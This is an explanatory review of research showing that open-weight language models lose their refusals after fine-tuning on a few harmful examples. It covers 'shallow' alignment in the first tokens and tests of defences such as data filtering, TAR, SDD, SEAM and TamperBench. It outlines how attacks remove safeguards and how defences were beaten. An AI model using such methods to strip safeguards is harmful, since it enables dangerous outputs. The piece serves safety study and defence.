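*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) offers a second account, which concerns where in a response safety training takes effect. (Xiangyu Qi also led the 2023 study that used 10 harmful examples.) The researchers call safety training shallow if it mainly changes the model's choice of the first few tokens, the words or parts of words in which it writes, just enough to start a refusal.

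Refusals begin in very uniform ways. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. To test how much the opening matters, the team supplied the first words of the base model's responses. Without these words, the base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. The rate fell to 16.4% when the response had to start with "I cannot", and to 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model had learned from ordinary text that such an apology isn't usually followed by the thing refused.

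The team then compared the chat model with its base model one token at a time. They fed both models the same harmful answers and measured how far their predictions for the next token differed. At position *t* the measure is

*D*ₜ = Σ *p*(*w*) log [*p*(*w*) ÷ *q*(*w*)],

where the sum runs over every possible next token *w*, and *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the chat model and the base model give it. The result is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as they diverge. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, a Google model, it was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would.

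Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People who write sample refusals refuse from the start, and nobody naturally writes half of a harmful answer before declining to finish it. Training by reward has the same problem, because a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening and so is rarely trained to recover from one.

Fine-tuning on harmful examples makes its largest corrections at the opening of a response, because the chat model's error is largest there. If the model gives a compliant first word a probability of 0.001, that word adds 6.9 (−log 0.001) to the sum that fine-tuning reduces, whereas a later word with a probability of 0.5 adds only 0.7. When Qi's team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the error, the corrections and the change in the model's predictions were all largest at the first tokens. The share of harmful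 responses rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after only six updates to the weights.

These measurements show only a correlation between the change in the opening and the loss of safety. An experiment in the earlier version of the paper, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), comes closer to showing a cause. The researchers repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty that kept the model's first five tokens close to the original. With the penalty, 4.6% of responses were harmful, compared with 88.9% without it. This is good evidence that the opening matters, but the penalty cannot protect a downloaded model, since whoever fine-tunes a private copy can leave it out.

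The account doesn't explain every weakness of safety training, as its authors say. When Qi and colleagues trained a Llama-2 model to recover from harmful openings, fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo its refusals, though in several cases less completely. How shallow the safety training is also depends on the method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged form of safety training that suppressed harmful text between the 20th and 100th tokens about 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method did. This measures how deep the suppression reaches, not whether it would survive fine-tuning.

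*Shadow Alignment* tested neither account. Some of its results fit both, especially the loss of refusals in held-out categories, which one shared habit of refusing would explain. Others fit a strict reading of the second account less well. The unaltered LLaMa-2 model once agreed in French to help and then declined partway through, so its safety training affected more than the opening of that response. Fine-tuning on English examples also undid refusals in Chinese, which begin with entirely different tokens, so it must have changed something more general than the probability of a few English words. Yang and colleagues called the transfer between languages surprising and left its mechanism to future work.

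## Have the three proposed defences worked?

None of the three defences has yet kept an open-weight model's refusals intact against a determined person with a copy of the weights. Filtering the training data has given the most durable protection so far, but it limits what a model knows about chosen subjects and does not make the model refuse.

Yang and colleagues proposed the defences in one paragraph of their conclusion and tested none of them. They suggested that developers filter harmful text out of the training data, make safeguards harder to remove (for example by adversarial training, which means training the model against simulated attacks), and build models that self-destruct when someone trains them toward harm. Developers have to apply any of these defences before release, because whoever downloads the model controls further training.

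### Filtering the training data

Shadow alignment relies on knowledge that the model gained in pre-training. If the developer removes text on a dangerous subject from the pre-training data, the model never learns that subject, and an attacker would have to teach the subject to the model.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and tried to keep biology that might help someone make a weapon out of the training data. The strong filter discarded every document that a keyword search flagged as suspicious, between 8 and 10% of the total. A weaker version used a small classifier in the last stage of training to keep flagged documents that were harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing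 needed for training.

The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on expert biology that is harmless in itself but close to dangerous knowledge. When the models had to judge each answer separately, those trained on filtered data scored at about chance. They showed no apparent loss of general knowledge or common sense.

The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for up to 10,000 steps (updates to the weights) on about 300 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subjects. That is thousands of times as much text as the 100 examples in *Shadow Alignment*. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after pre-training. Further training on Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles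 a model's internal processing of harmful subjects.

Ten thousand training steps took about 17 hours on two GPUs (34 GPU hours), which is still cheap. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect the main obstacle to be a shortage of good data, since the research data and tests they relied on cost more than $200,000 to produce. Yang's team did not face this obstacle, because existing language models could write examples of compliance.

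A filtered model can still use knowledge that someone supplies in the prompt. O'Brien's team wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant summary. A search tool could supply such text automatically, although a person with that tool could also read the text directly. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using supplied text, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

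The other limit matters more for shadow alignment. Two other teams had filtered toxic and generally harmful text out of training data, and their models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien's team retested models from one of those projects and found no consistent gain against fine-tuning. They suggest that precise facts come from a few documents, which a filter can catch, whereas a tendency to comply or to use abusive language requires no precise knowledge. This hypothesis fits both sets of results.

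Filtering lowers accuracy but not compliance in the formula that multiplies the two. A filtered model could therefore have a violation rate of 99% and still give worthless answers about the filtered subject. Filtering would do little to prevent hate speech, which needs no expertise. It would also be hard to apply to malware, because much of the relevant knowledge is ordinary programming.

### Safeguards that resist fine-tuning

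The best-known attempt at a harder-to-remove safeguard is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, built on adversarial training. The developer starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard and repeats these steps:

1. Make a temporary copy of the model and fine-tune it on harmful data, as an attacker would.
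2. Measure how far the attack on the copy succeeded.
3. Adjust the original model's weights so that the same attack would succeed less, while a second measure penalises any loss of ordinary skill.

In symbols, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise

*a* × average of *H*(attack(θ)) + *b* × *R*(θ).

*H* is the harm measured after a simulated attack, and the average runs over several kinds of attack. *R* is how much ordinary skill the model has lost before any attack. It grows when the model predicts harmless text less well, or when its internal activity on that text drifts from where it started. The constants *a* and *b* set the balance between the two aims. Tracing how each original weight affects the attacked copy would take far too much computing, so TAR instead calculates the correction the copy needs and applies it to the original.

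The choice of *H* mattered. When the team rewarded a large error in the attacker's training, the model learned to make the error rise sharply in the first few steps, but the attacker then recovered. For dangerous knowledge, the team got better results by rewarding the attacked copy for being uncertain about every next word.

The next table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on questions about three kinds of weapons knowledge, where guessing gives 25%. The scores after attack are averages over up to 26 fine-tuning attacks. The last two columns give accuracy on unrelated subjects.

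| Subject | Undefended | TAR, before attack | TAR, after attack | Other subjects, undefended | Other subjects, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

On these averages TAR looks strong, though it lowered scores on unrelated knowledge by about 11 points. The team also built a version to protect refusals, which is more relevant to shadow alignment, but it was much less effective. After five fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model. (The paper's text gives 61.7% instead of 63.9%.) The protection also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

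Even the stronger results were not very reliable when retested. Qi, Wei and colleagues reran three of the attacks on the biology version with the original code in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (ICLR 2025). They ran each attack five times and changed almost nothing except the random order of the training data. Tamirisa's team had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third recovered about 45% accuracy. In the reruns, the best of the five attempts at each attack recovered more than 60%, close to the undefended model's accuracy. The best attempt is a better guide to security than the average because an attacker can keep trying and needs only one success.

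Qi and colleagues also found a likely reason for TAR's apparent strength. Fine-tuning a TAR model began with very large corrections, which probably ruined the attacker's training run. Modest changes to the training settings prevented these corrections. Tamirisa's team had seen a similar sharp rise in early error with their first choice of *H* and had tried to change the design to prevent it.

The hidden knowledge also came back when the team fine-tuned the model on harmless material that TAR was supposed to leave alone. That material could not have taught the model the restricted biology, so TAR must have suppressed the knowledge without deleting it. RepNoise, a second defence that pushes a model's internal response to harmful questions toward random noise, had the same weakness, and 100 benign examples were enough to bring back much of the harmful behavior.

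The study did not retest the refusal version of TAR, because the original paper reported only a marginal benefit. Its main recommendation is that developers state exactly which attacks a defence can withstand. It compares this to how safes are rated, where one certificate means a safe resists an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

Defences against fine-tuning may also leave models open to simpler attacks. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) used attacks that involved no fine-tuning to raise the success rate of harmful requests on protected models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

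### Models that destroy themselves

Peter Henderson and colleagues had proposed the third defence before Yang's team recommended it. Their *Self-Destructing Models* (2022) describes how to train a model to be hard to adapt to a harmful task but still good at its intended one. They wanted misuse to require more computing, data and skill. They demonstrated the method on BERT-style models, an older type that analyses text but is not built for conversation. Despite its name, the method mainly blocks harmful learning. Later teams tried to make such learning damage the whole model, which is closer to what Yang's team had in mind.

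In *SDD* (Self-Degraded Defense), Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained the model on about 8,000 harmful questions, each paired with a good but irrelevant answer, such as instructions for making coffee. An attacker who later fine-tunes the model makes harmful answers more probable and these irrelevant answers less probable. Because the irrelevant answers are competent, ordinary writing, Chen's team expected the attack to make the model less competent in general.

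This reasoning is weakest where it moves from harmful questions to all other questions. A paragraph about coffee can become less likely after a question about weapons without becoming less likely after a question about coffee. The paper's mathematical argument shows only that general ability falls under certain conditions, so the case for SDD depends on the experiments.

In the team's own tests, harmful fine-tuning also damaged the protected model's general performance. A protected Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 47.0 on MMLU before harmful fine-tuning and 29.3 afterwards, not far above guessing. Ordinary fine-tuning left it at 49.1. None of the protected model's responses received the highest harm grade after 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples, whereas 80.0% of the undefended model's responses did after 100. Some of the protected model's responses may still have received lower harm grades.

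Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, link harmful training and general damage more directly. Their method, SEAM, uses gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight, that shows which way to change the weights to make an error rise fastest. Training moves the weights the opposite way. Let *g*ₕ be the gradient for harmful examples and *g*ₒ the gradient for ordinary ones. A small training step of size η on harmful examples changes the error on ordinary tasks by approximately

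−η (*g*ₕ · *g*ₒ),

where the dot stands for multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. If the gradients point in similar directions, the sum is positive and the ordinary error falls. If they point in opposite directions, the sum is negative, and each step toward harm makes the model worse at everything else.

SEAM trains the model until the two gradients oppose each other. It also raises the model's initial error on harmful answers, so that an attacker needs more steps and does more damage. It adds examples of refusals to keep the model stable. When the team left out the part that makes the gradients oppose each other, attacks no longer reduced general ability, which is good evidence that this part causes the collapse.

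Before any attack, a SEAM version of Llama-2-7B averaged 50.8% on four general tests, compared with 51.6% for the original. The strongest attack in the main comparison, with 1,000 harmful examples, lowered that average to below 30%. Weaker attacks lowered it less but produced little harmful text. Wang and colleagues describe this as a dilemma for the attacker, who must choose between a harmful model and a capable one.

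In a test of SEAM on kinds of harm that its protective training had not covered, the weakest attack raised the model's harmfulness score to 11.7% and left its general ability at 49.7%. The researchers count a model as compromised when harmfulness exceeds 10% and ability stays above 30%, so by their own rule this attack narrowly succeeded. The undefended model's harmfulness score reached 27.1% under the same attack. The researchers tried several attacks designed to get around SEAM, but they call for more work on attacks that preserve ability, and they have not tested the method on very large models.

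### The same attacks on many models

Researchers who invent a defence usually choose the attacks to test it on. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering, including harmful and ordinary fine-tuning and direct changes to a model's internal activity. The University of Waterloo's announcement about leading open models was based on these tests. For each model and attack, the team tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the one with the highest StrongREJECT score. They excluded any result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than 10%.

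This limit makes TamperBench a direct test of self-destruction, because an attack that wrecked the model would exceed it. For all 21 models, which had at most 8 billion weights, at least one attack stayed within the limit and produced a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 out of 1. In a smaller trial on two larger models, fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples produced scores of 0.86 for Qwen3-32B and 0.93 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

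Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened. TAR gave the clearest improvement, lowering the worst-case score from 0.88 to 0.76. However, even before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of this gap arose because the TAR model ignored the required answer format, but most of it came from wrong answers, so the model would be poor for ordinary users as well as attackers.

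Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences, including SDD, to three models. On two of these, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, SDD's average score under malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended model's. An attacker who tries enough attack settings can therefore avoid the collapse that Chen's team observed, at least on these models. Hossain's team used the defence settings from the original SDD paper, which were chosen for older models, and better ones might help.

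Tuning two other defences, TAR and Booster, helped against a weakened attack, a short fine-tuning run in which only 2% of the data was harmful. Booster, which trains a model to reduce the effect of harmful updates, cut the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, and TAR cut it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Against the full attack, every version still scored at least 0.82. Such defences may be useful when someone fine-tunes a model for honest reasons on data that contains a few bad examples. They would not stop the attack in *Shadow Alignment*, where all the examples came from forbidden categories.

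Independent tests have often found defences less durable than their developers claimed. Hossain's team cites a review by Casper and others, in which developers often reported that their defences withstood thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers found that the best withstood several hundred. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate is lower, at dozens of examples, though examples and steps are different units. TamperBench did not test SEAM or filtered models, so the evidence for both still comes mainly from the teams that developed them.

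### What this means for releasing weights

In their ethics statement, Yang and colleagues defend both open release and their decision to publish the attack. They acknowledge a notable risk of misuse but argue that silence would let malicious people exploit the weakness unnoticed and give developers no reason to fix it. Events support part of this argument, since two other teams reported much the same weakness in the same month and withholding one paper would have hidden very little. The argument is stronger for publishing the finding than for publishing every detail, and Lermen's team showed that the finding can be published alone when it reported its result but kept its data private.

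The failure of the defences strengthens the case for caution about open release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses that safeguards on open-weight models are easier to remove, and the later tests do not contradict this. Tamirisa and colleagues add that a developer may have failed in its legal duty of reasonable care if its model is easy to turn to serious harm.

Withholding weights does not remove the problem, because some companies let customers fine-tune closed models. The 10 examples that undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals were submitted through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, and Qi, Wei and their co-authors warn that harmful fine-tuning can be hard to monitor there too. However, a company can still tighten or close such a service after discovering abuse.

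Until a defence survives outside testing, a developer deciding whether to release weights has to assume that someone will remove the refusals. The sensible test is to remove them first and measure what the model can do. Few developers have shown that they do this. In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no sign in public disclosures of comprehensive testing after safeguards were removed. They also found that Meta generally published no quantitative estimates of dangerous capabilities for its Llama models. OpenAI was an exception with gpt-oss, for which it published a worst-case study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).
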